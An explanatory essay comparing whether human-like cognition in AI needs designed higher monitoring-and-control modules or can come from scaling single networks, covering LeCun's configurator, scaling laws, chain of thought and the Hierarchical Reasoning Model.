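# Higher modules or more scale: two proposed routes to human-like cognition in AI

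## What each side claims, and the terms needed to judge it

A cognitive architecture is the overall plan of a thinking system, natural or artificial: which parts it has, what each part does, and how information passes between them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much of that plan people must design in advance. On one view, human-like cognition needs at least two levels. Lower parts perceive, remember, predict and act, while separate higher parts interpret what the lower ones are doing and regulate them, roughly as a student stuck on a sum stops, works out why, and tries another method. This view draws on the psychology of memory, early AI and neuroscience. Its best-known advocate is probably Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters). Dina (2026) reported in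 *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end and has left Meta to build systems of another kind at his start-up, AMI.

Large language models are the main product of the other route, scale. They are neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in a text through small corrections to their weights, made over enormous amounts of training text. The companies that build them expect a single network, made larger and trained on more data, to acquire whatever human-like cognition requires without anyone designing it in. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, call this "hyperscaling" and describe it as the dominant paradigm in AI research. They are critics of the practice, but its defenders would be unlikely to dispute that description.

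The dispute is hard to settle because working systems combine several features. A puzzle solver may have a part that checks its moves, a loop that lets it run for longer, and unusually good training examples. Any of these could explain a high score. People also mean different things by "human-like", so two researchers can agree on every result and still disagree about which side is right.

### The terms

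A module is a part of a system that does one job and exchanges limited information with the other parts. In a car's navigation system, the unit that works out the car's position from satellite signals is a module that gives the route planner only a pair of coordinates. A higher module takes the state or output of other modules as its input, and its output changes what they do. A unit that compared the car's position with the planned route, and restarted the planner when the car left the route, would be a higher module. It would deal only with the other two units, not with the road itself.

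A single network is one that its designers train as a whole, without dividing it into parts with assigned jobs. For example, a network might take in camera images and output steering angles, with training adjusting all of its weights to bring those angles closer to a human driver's. A network still counts as single if it develops parts that do different jobs during training.

A feedforward pass is one run of a network from input to output through a fixed number of layers, with no loop. A fifty-layer network that labels photographs takes the same fifty steps whether the picture is easy or hard. A language model makes one such pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. In a September 2026 lecture, printed in an edited Chinese version in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun argued that no reasoning happens inside the network during that pass. He treated chain of thought, the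 intermediate text a model writes and then reads before answering, as a way to compensate. His claim that no reasoning happens during a pass goes further than the definition warrants, because a fixed number of layers limits how long a computation can run but indicates little about what kind of computation it is.

Recurrence means feeding a network's state or output back into it, so that it applies the same weights repeatedly. A small network that can add one column of digits and pass on the carry can add numbers of any length if it runs once per column. A higher module also involves a loop, so the two are easy to confuse. The carry digit is only an intermediate result, while a higher module needs information about how the calculation is going, for instance that the last three columns took too long or gave an impossible digit.

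"Human-like" has three senses. The first is human-level ability, which a pocket calculator far exceeds at multiplication. The second is a human pattern of behaviour and error. The calculator lacks this because, unlike people, it never slows down on long numbers or forgets a carry. A program that made mistakes where people make them would be human-like in this sense even if it were worse at sums. The third is brain-like internal organisation, which a network would have if its parts corresponded to the brain areas active in calculation, whatever its scores.

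### Monitoring and control

"Interpret" and "regulate" are loose words, which the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens made precise while studying how people manage their own memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognitive processes into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Information flows between the levels in two directions. Monitoring sends information up to update the model. Control sends information down to change either the state of the object-level process or the process itself, by starting, continuing or ending an action. Control yields no information about its own effects, so a system also needs monitoring to correct itself. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level.

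Nelson and Narens described three arrangements that fall short of this. The first has control without feedback, and the second, which they call "spylike", has monitoring without control (their example is a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history). In the third, two parts inform each other as equals, like two department chairmen, and neither is meta to the other. These cases help classify AI systems, because a part that engineers describe as a controller often has only monitoring or only control.

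Their main example is a student preparing for an examination. The student decides how well each item must be learned, studies it, judges how well it has been learned, and continues until that judgement meets the standard. The judgement is monitoring, and the decision to continue or stop is control. People do spend longer studying items they expect to find hard. But when Nelson and his colleague Leonesio told people in one experiment to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, the participants later recalled only 49%. They used their monitoring to decide when to stop, but the monitoring was inaccurate. We therefore need to measure whether a system uses its self-monitoring separately from how accurate that monitoring is.

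Nelson and Narens defined the levels by the direction in which information flows. Their definition doesn't require two separate mechanisms, so one network might play both roles.

### The argument for higher modules

Advocates seldom write the argument out in steps. It comes to something like this:

1. Human-like cognition includes coping when a routine fails: detecting the failure, changing the method, giving up in time.
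2. A system can cope in this way only if something in it adjusts its processing in the light of how that processing is going.
3. Whatever makes the adjustments needs a model of the process that it adjusts.
4. The part that does the work cannot also hold that model and make those adjustments, or cannot do so well enough.
5. So human-like cognition needs a higher module, separate from the modules that it regulates.

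Few people on either side would deny the first two premises. For the third, Nelson and Narens relied on the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem is weaker than that wording suggests, because it covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, and "model" means only that the regulator's responses correspond in a regular way to the system's states. A fairly crude mechanism can meet that definition without mental simulation and without being a separate device.

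Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which infers a separate part from a function. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, made the classic case for building complicated things out of parts. In a 1962 essay he imagined two watchmakers, each assembling watches of about a thousand pieces. One builds sub-assemblies of ten pieces that hold together on their own. The other has to start the whole watch again after every interruption and hardly ever finishes one. Simon concluded that complex systems which evolve will tend to be "nearly decomposable", with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts. This is a good reason to expect modules, but it gives less support to *higher* modules, because a part in Simon's hierarchy does not necessarily control the parts it contains. The argument is also about efficiency, since sub-assemblies make the watchmaker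 faster.

Marvin Minsky and Aaron Sloman argued for the commanding kind. In the 1980s Minsky, another of AI's founders, described an "A-brain" connected to the world and a "B-brain" connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain could detect that the A-brain was repeating itself without progress and interrupt it. He later wrote of "critics", parts that recognise a type of difficulty and switch on a different way of thinking. Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, proposed an architecture of three layers: a reactive layer, a deliberative layer that considers hypothetical situations, and a meta-management layer that monitors, evaluates and redirects the other processes. Both men inferred what minds must contain from what minds can do. Using this inference as evidence for the fourth premise is circular unless somebody also shows that no other arrangement could do the same.

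Neuroscience provides firmer evidence, at least about brains. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour despite a strong habit of reading the word. Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2001 that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps the current goal active and biases processing elsewhere in favour of that goal. In the same year, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, detects conflict between competing responses and so triggers more control. Together, the two proposals describe something much like monitoring and control in neighbouring regions. They bear directly on brain-like organisation, but they don't show that a machine needs it to reach human-level ability.

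The work of Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to popularise mental modules, fits awkwardly with this side's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine marks of a module from his 1983 book. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it works. For example, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one with arrowheads pointing in and one with arrowheads pointing out, still look unequal to somebody who has just measured them. Another mark is that the rest of the mind has little access to a module's intermediate steps. Fodor's modules are therefore hard to control or monitor from above. He also held that the central systems, which settle what to believe and what to do, are not modular, because almost anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant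 to those decisions. If he is right, the higher level in humans is not a module in his sense.

Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers disagree. They think the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and planning, but they use a less demanding definition of a module. Other critics doubt that even perception is encapsulated. Listeners who hear a cough followed by "eel" hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange, which suggests that context influences speech perception. Anyone who believes in higher modules should welcome that finding, because they could not regulate a lower part that nothing can influence. The looser definition of a module given above, which requires limited exchange instead of encapsulation, allows for this influence.

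### Two current versions

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts what would follow from possible actions. A cost module measures how bad a state is as a single number; one component is fixed and covers things like pain and hunger, while another learns to predict future costs. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost. The sixth module, the configurator, is a higher module in the full sense because it takes input from all the others and adjusts their parameters and patterns of attention to suit the task. It might, for example, prime perception to pick out one item in a cluttered drawer.

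LeCun calls the configurator necessary, but both reasons he gives are about efficiency. A single world model that the configurator can adjust for each task takes less memory than a separate model for every skill, and the system can apply what it learns in one task to another. The drawback is that the agent can do only one task at a time. He thinks the configurator's most important function may be setting subgoals, but he left open how it could learn to break a task into them. Four months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had listed how to build and train the configurator among the details still to be worked out.

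By late 2026 researchers had built pieces of the design. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper LeCun co-wrote, stacks several world models on top of one another. Each predicts a compressed description of the future instead of the future image, and each level takes steps twice as long as those of the level below. To plan, the top level searches for a course to the goal. The first state on that course becomes the target for the next level down, and the process repeats until the bottom level produces movements. When a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computing power for planning than a single level did.

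The upper levels control the lower ones by setting their targets, but monitor them less closely. An upper level receives a description of the robot and the maze that keeps the robot's position but loses the pose of its legs. This description doesn't include how well the lower planner is performing. The planning procedure also doesn't adjust perception or prediction for each task, as a configurator would.

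Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied that retuning to perception only in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. In their system, ConfigWM, a description of the task in words determines which parts of an image enter the world model's state. They tested it by adding up to eight moving lookalikes of the relevant object. With eight lookalikes, ConfigWM kept on average 83.8% of the success rate it had with none, compared with 42.0% for the rival systems. Setting perception for the task clearly helped in these simulated scenes. But the setting comes from a task description supplied from outside, and ConfigWM does not revise it when things go badly, so in Nelson and Narens's terms this is control without feedback.

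Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI still lacked a unified "control plane" to select inputs, adjust goals and route information between parts. Their candidate, System M, would receive a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and would open or close the pathways between a system that learns by watching, one that learns by acting, and a memory. At present, they point out, engineers do that job by hand when they choose the data and decide when to move to the next phase of training. They offer System M as a blueprint, in which an outer search modelled on evolution would find its rules, which would then stay fixed for the agent's lifetime.

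Much of LeCun's public case against language models has nothing to do with configurators. In the lecture that Leiphone printed, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the senses as all the public text on the internet contains, roughly 10<sup>14</sup>, and concludes that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a single network trained on video would meet this objection as well as a modular one would.

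The second current version begins as a theory of the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than nine-tenths of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies. It sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals, which is why similar learning machinery produces different behavior in a squirrel than in a human. The steering subsystem can also act alone. For example, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem makes the mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead.

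Byrnes's steering subsystem is a regulator, but hardly a higher one in the everyday sense. It has its own simple processing of sights, tastes and smells, and no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, which exist only in the learning subsystem. Its nearest counterpart in LeCun's design is the fixed part of the cost module, and it has no obvious equivalent of the configurator. Byrnes's view partly supports both camps. He thinks that a learning system may need some built-in drives, such as curiosity, to get started at all. But he also thinks, much as believers in scale would, that flexible intelligence depends on a hugely enlarged learning subsystem and that many human drives, including the social ones, are not required for intelligence.

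### The rival claim

Advocates of scale hold that training will build whatever regulation a task needs. If good performance depends on a network catching its own mistakes, changes to the weights that help it do so will reduce its error, and training will tend to keep them, whether or not anybody understands the form they take. Advocates also argue that a module added by hand locks in its designers' guess about how thinking works and may become an obstacle later. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat built-in human knowledge. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how prediction error falls as networks, data and computing power grow, quantify the expected gains from scale. The argument holds only if regulation lowers error during training, so a network that never meets a task on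 which self-correction helps has no pressure to develop it.

### Necessary, useful, designed in

The claim that human-like cognition needs higher modules can mean that such modules are necessary, that they are useful, or that designers have to build them in. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it established another.

The strongest claim is that a higher module is necessary. A single network would refute it if the network did the human-like thing and a competent search found no separate regulating part in it. One network's failure is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a larger network or a better training set may succeed later. The evidence would be stronger if networks kept failing as size and data grew while a system with a higher module succeeded on the same data. A proof would be stronger still. Researchers have proved, under standard assumptions in the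 theory of computation, that a feedforward pass of fixed depth cannot carry out certain computations that require ever more steps in sequence. But these results don't show that a higher module is necessary, because recurrence or a chain of thought can supply the missing loop without one.

Showing that a module is useful requires a fair comparison. Researchers can compare two systems that have the same data and the same budget of parameters and computing power, and differ only in the module. Or they can use ablation, which means removing or disabling a component to measure what it contributed. Comparisons often go wrong because the new module also adds parameters or passes. In a careful comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a second hierarchy in which all levels shared one kind of description. On the maze, its success rate was little more than half that of their three-level system, so the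 more abstract descriptions helped. When they kept the abstract descriptions but let only the bottom level plan, success fell to about 22%, so planning in stages helped too. The benefit varied by task, however. On two of their other three tasks the two hierarchies scored about the same, and on one of those a third level made results worse, probably because it left less usable training data.

The claim about design concerns where the module comes from. To refute it, researchers would need to find a set of units, inside a network trained as a whole, that carries information about the network's own processing, and show that disabling those units damages self-correction but not ordinary performance. Finding specialised units would not be enough, because units that matter for grammar or arithmetic may amount to modules but do not regulate anything. The claim would be supported if networks of many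 sizes never developed a regulating part but improved when researchers added one by hand.

Design is also a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of levels and the direction of command, but let training determine what each level represents. Dupoux and colleagues would let an evolutionary search find the rules of System M. The human brain is a disputed example. One side can say that the genome specifies the brain's division of labour, so it was designed in. The other can answer that evolution is a search process with no designer, and therefore an example of training on a very large scale.

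To test any of the three claims, researchers also need to specify which sense of "human-like" they mean. For human-level ability, they can use test scores. For human patterns of behaviour, they have to compare the machine's errors, response times or choices with those of people. For brain-like organisation, they have to examine what the system's parts respond to and what fails when those parts are disabled. A claim can be true in one sense and false in another. For example, if the human brain contains a separate monitor and controller, a machine organised like a brain must contain one too, more or less by definition, but a machine without one might still be able to do what people can do.

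## Large language models: how far scale has carried one network

Large language models are the biggest test so far of the proposal that more scale leads to human-like cognition. Their designers did not give them a module to monitor and correct the rest of the network, yet the best of them now settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. How strongly this supports the proposal depends on whether the ability came from size and training text or from what companies have added since.

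### The case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and a more general method that can use more computing power eventually overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture what players know. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He warns against "building in how we think we think" and suggests that only search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

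A higher module looks like this mistake, a theory of thinking turned into a component. But Sutton also wants designers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and an advocate of higher modules could call regulation one of those. LeCun's configurator, for example, contains no knowledge of chess or kitchens. The history is also mixed. The vision networks that Sutton praises have a built-in assumption, convolution, which makes them look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on search and learning, but people had chosen to divide the work between a search procedure and separately trained networks that proposed moves and judged positions.

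Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear case of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use a great deal of computing power but also a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The writer Gwern Branwen turned the historical argument into a prediction in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. In the weak form, which Branwen ascribed to Google's laboratory DeepMind, researchers still have to reproduce the brain module by module, and scale only makes each module work well. Much of the dispute about higher modules is between these two forms.

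### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The strong form owed much of its appeal to measurements of prediction error, or loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average across every token in the test text, and lower is better. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

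Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth hardly affected loss within a wide range. This encouraged believers in scale, because a network's arrangement seemed to matter much less than its size. But the finding is about the network's proportions and doesn't extend to adding a part with a different job.

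Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor could not get every next word right. The second term is the penalty for limited network size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

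For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, these terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. This halves the part of the loss that training can remove. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens rises from about 14% to about 16%. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computing.

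The formula has no term for architecture. A better design would change the constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged later researchers to look for designs and training methods with larger exponents. The law therefore describes what one kind of network gains from scale but can't predict whether a network with a higher module would gain more.

The immediate use of scaling laws was to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Under the 2020 law, the best use of ten times as much computing was a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Under the 2022 law, model size and data should grow equally. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored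 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 paper's search for the best constants had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Their constants give about 1.97 and 1.89 for the two models in the example. The floor, E, rises to 1.82, so no network of this kind, however large, could reach the 1.81 that the original constants predict.

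The practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter still held after this correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust. The formula has done less well as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse as the difference in computing power between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts grows. *Skaling* (2026) offers a revised formula with smaller errors in most tests. The 20-token rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but companies also deliberately depart from it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

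### What the loss records of 2026 show

AI companies seldom publish the loss of their best models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reported it for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. He argues that AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

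Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times. Steady growth in scale should make loss fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before. Either OpenAI suddenly scaled up much faster, or it found better data and methods.

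Both may have happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining (the initial training on text) for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, without claiming to know it is true. If gw is right, the steep fall is mostly delayed progress.

The flat stretch of the curve before it is more relevant to the bet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, and from the move to models that reason at length. He makes one exception, for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The curve may be unreliable,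 because the test sample is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

Other evidence points the same way, though. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines many capability tests. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores still rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (the 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This speedup appears first in OpenAI's models, and in Anthropic's only in late 2025.

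Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while hardly changing the loss. Conversely, OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026 without a matching jump in two indices of capability. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of thought can improve on tests without a change in its loss.

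### The fixed-depth limit

A longer chain of thought helps partly because a single feedforward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, while the operations within a layer run in parallel. The number of steps that can each build on the previous one therefore depends on the number of layers. Wider layers and more training data don't increase it.

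For many problems this hardly matters. Anyone adding a thousand numbers can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Repeated squaring can be harder to split up. Squaring 7 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 gives 16, and repeating the process on each result gives 25, 31 and 4. With a very large divisor whose factors are secret, nobody knows how to reach the millionth remainder much sooner than by working through all the earlier ones.

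William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) for the transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models. If a transformer's internal numbers have limited precision, one pass can solve only problems that a certain class of fixed-depth circuits can also solve. Under standard assumptions, that excludes many ordinary step-by-step computations. The theorem concerns problems whose size grows without limit, so a deep network may still solve short cases in one pass and fail only on longer ones.

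Writing removes the bound, because at the end of each pass the model adds one token to the text, and the next pass takes in that token at the bottom layer. In the squaring example, the model can write 16, read it, write 25, and so on. A network of 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence, using the same weights throughout. Later passes can also look up what earlier passes computed, but that information moves only upwards through the layers. Only the written token carries information from higher layers back to lower ones, and with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries less than 18 bits.

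Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Writing out the intermediate steps greatly raised accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially for networks with few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, if it can write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

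The phrase "single feedforward network" therefore describes a language model accurately for one token at most. Over a whole answer, the model is recurrent, because it feeds each token it produces back through the same weights. It is still a single network, since nobody has divided it into parts with separate jobs. LeCun is right that chain of thought makes up for a limit on each pass, but running in a loop still lets the system overcome that limit.

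Even the claim about one token may be out of date. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. The post also collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out any reasoning. This evidence counts against LeCun's stronger claim that no reasoning happens inside a pass.

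None of these loops is a higher module, because they give the network time to detect an error and change course but contain nothing that makes it do so.

### What companies add to scale and data

When companies use reinforcement learning to train a model in mathematics and programming, the model attempts the same problem many times. A program checks each result, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests on the code. Training then changes the weights to make the kinds of text that led to correct results more likely. Nobody prescribes how the model should reason. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way in early 2025, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it went back over its earlier steps more often. This is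 roughly what advocates of scale predict will happen when self-correction is rewarded.

A second addition is longer reasoning. A company can let a trained model write more before it answers, and pay for the extra passes, but then a person or a system has to decide how much reasoning each question needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described "a unified system that knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". At launch, the system had a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a separate switch that chose between them. The switch was designed to control other parts, but it based its choice on the conversation rather than on how the work was going, so in Nelson and Narens's terms it provided control without monitoring, at least during the task.

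The third addition is tools, along with the ordinary software that connects the model to them, called a harness. The harness carries out the model's commands, such as searching the web or running a program, and returns the results as text. A proof checker used this way provides some outside monitoring by identifying invalid steps in an argument, but it doesn't decide what to try next. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

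"Scale and data alone" is therefore a poor description of a frontier system, because reinforcement learning sets a different goal from predicting text, and tools do work that the network doesn't do. Pachocki's claim that the other methods harness what pretraining produced is more defensible but harder to test, because an improvement at constant loss, such as Ivanov found, could mean either that post-training adds ability or that it draws out ability that was already there.

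But the additions give little support to the case for higher modules either. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are general methods that can make use of more computing power, which is what Sutton recommended, and they don't split the network into modules. The parts people designed, such as GPT-5's switch and the harness, are much simpler than LeCun's configurator.

### Proofs and judgement

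The most striking evidence of ability comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In December Techkoll reported OpenAI's announcement that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which holds that a four-dimensional sphere can be made smooth in essentially only one way.

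In this field, language models have gone well past human-level ability in the ordinary sense. Most approaches to a hard problem fail, so research of this kind also requires noticing failure and trying something else, which is the coping that the argument for higher modules starts from. A person guiding the model may supply some of that regulation. The software around the model may also restart failed attempts or share work among many copies, which would make it a designed regulator. With those reservations, the results count heavily against the view that designers must build a higher module into the network. They do not show whether training produced one.

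The results are much weaker where no program can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include more open-ended work. In one task the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of these evaluations useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised coverage by MIT Technology Review. The same coverage describes continued exponential improvement on tasks that a program can check.

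Everyday work shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that benchmarks suggest models can complete with the length that OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so the ratios reflect both weaknesses of the models and features of the workplace.

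One explanation for the networks' weakness on open-ended tasks is that these tasks don't supply the reliable signal of success that reinforcement learning needs. Proponents of higher modules may instead think the networks lack a monitor to judge their own half-finished work. The first explanation seems better at present because it also accounts for why the same networks do so well in mathematics. A separate monitor would face the same difficulty, since it too would have to learn what good work looks like.

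### Does the view prevail?

What companies do in practice supports scaling, up to a point. Raschka expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining, although reinforcement learning and the harness have received most of the attention. But a company can pay for more scale because it makes a better product, and still think that human-like cognition also needs something else.

Researchers were much more doubtful when surveyed. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey with its panel report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of the 475 participants were academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".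 They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

Researchers may also overestimate how many of their colleagues believe in scale. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in language technology for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree.

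Scaling is therefore the prevailing practice, but much less clearly the prevailing view of what minds require. Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough do not all favour higher modules, either. Neither survey included a question about such modules, and a researcher who thinks scaling will fall short may instead want long-term memory, experience in the physical world or a different learning rule.

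## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its simpler successors

In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a small puzzle solver that beat far larger language models at a test of reasoning. It seemed to be the working example that believers in higher modules had lacked, with a slow upper level guiding a fast lower one. Wang, Li and colleagues took the idea from the brain, where the higher areas of the cortex work on longer timescales than the sensory areas below them. They meant the upper level to plan and the lower level to work out the details. Other researchers soon began removing parts of the model to find out which ones mattered, so it is now an unusually good test of whether a higher module was responsible for the results.

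### How the model works

The model receives a puzzle as a row of tokens. A Sudoku grid, for example, becomes 81 tokens, one for each cell. An input network turns these into lists of numbers, written x below. The model also keeps two states, z<sub>L</sub> for the low level and z<sub>H</sub> for the high level. Each state holds 512 numbers for every cell, which two small transformers rewrite as the model works. The transformers have the same four-layer design but separate weights.

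z<sub>L</sub> ← f<sub>L</sub>(z<sub>L</sub>, z<sub>H</sub>, x)  at every step

z<sub>H</sub> ← f<sub>H</sub>(z<sub>H</sub>, z<sub>L</sub>)  once every T steps

At each step, the low-level network f<sub>L</sub> updates its state using its previous state, the high-level state and the puzzle. After T steps, the high-level network f<sub>H</sub> updates its own state once, using the latest low-level state but without direct access to the puzzle. This completes one cycle, and the model runs N cycles. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) give a default of two for both N and T, so the order of updates is low, low, high, low, low, high. An output network then produces an answer for every cell from the high-level state alone.

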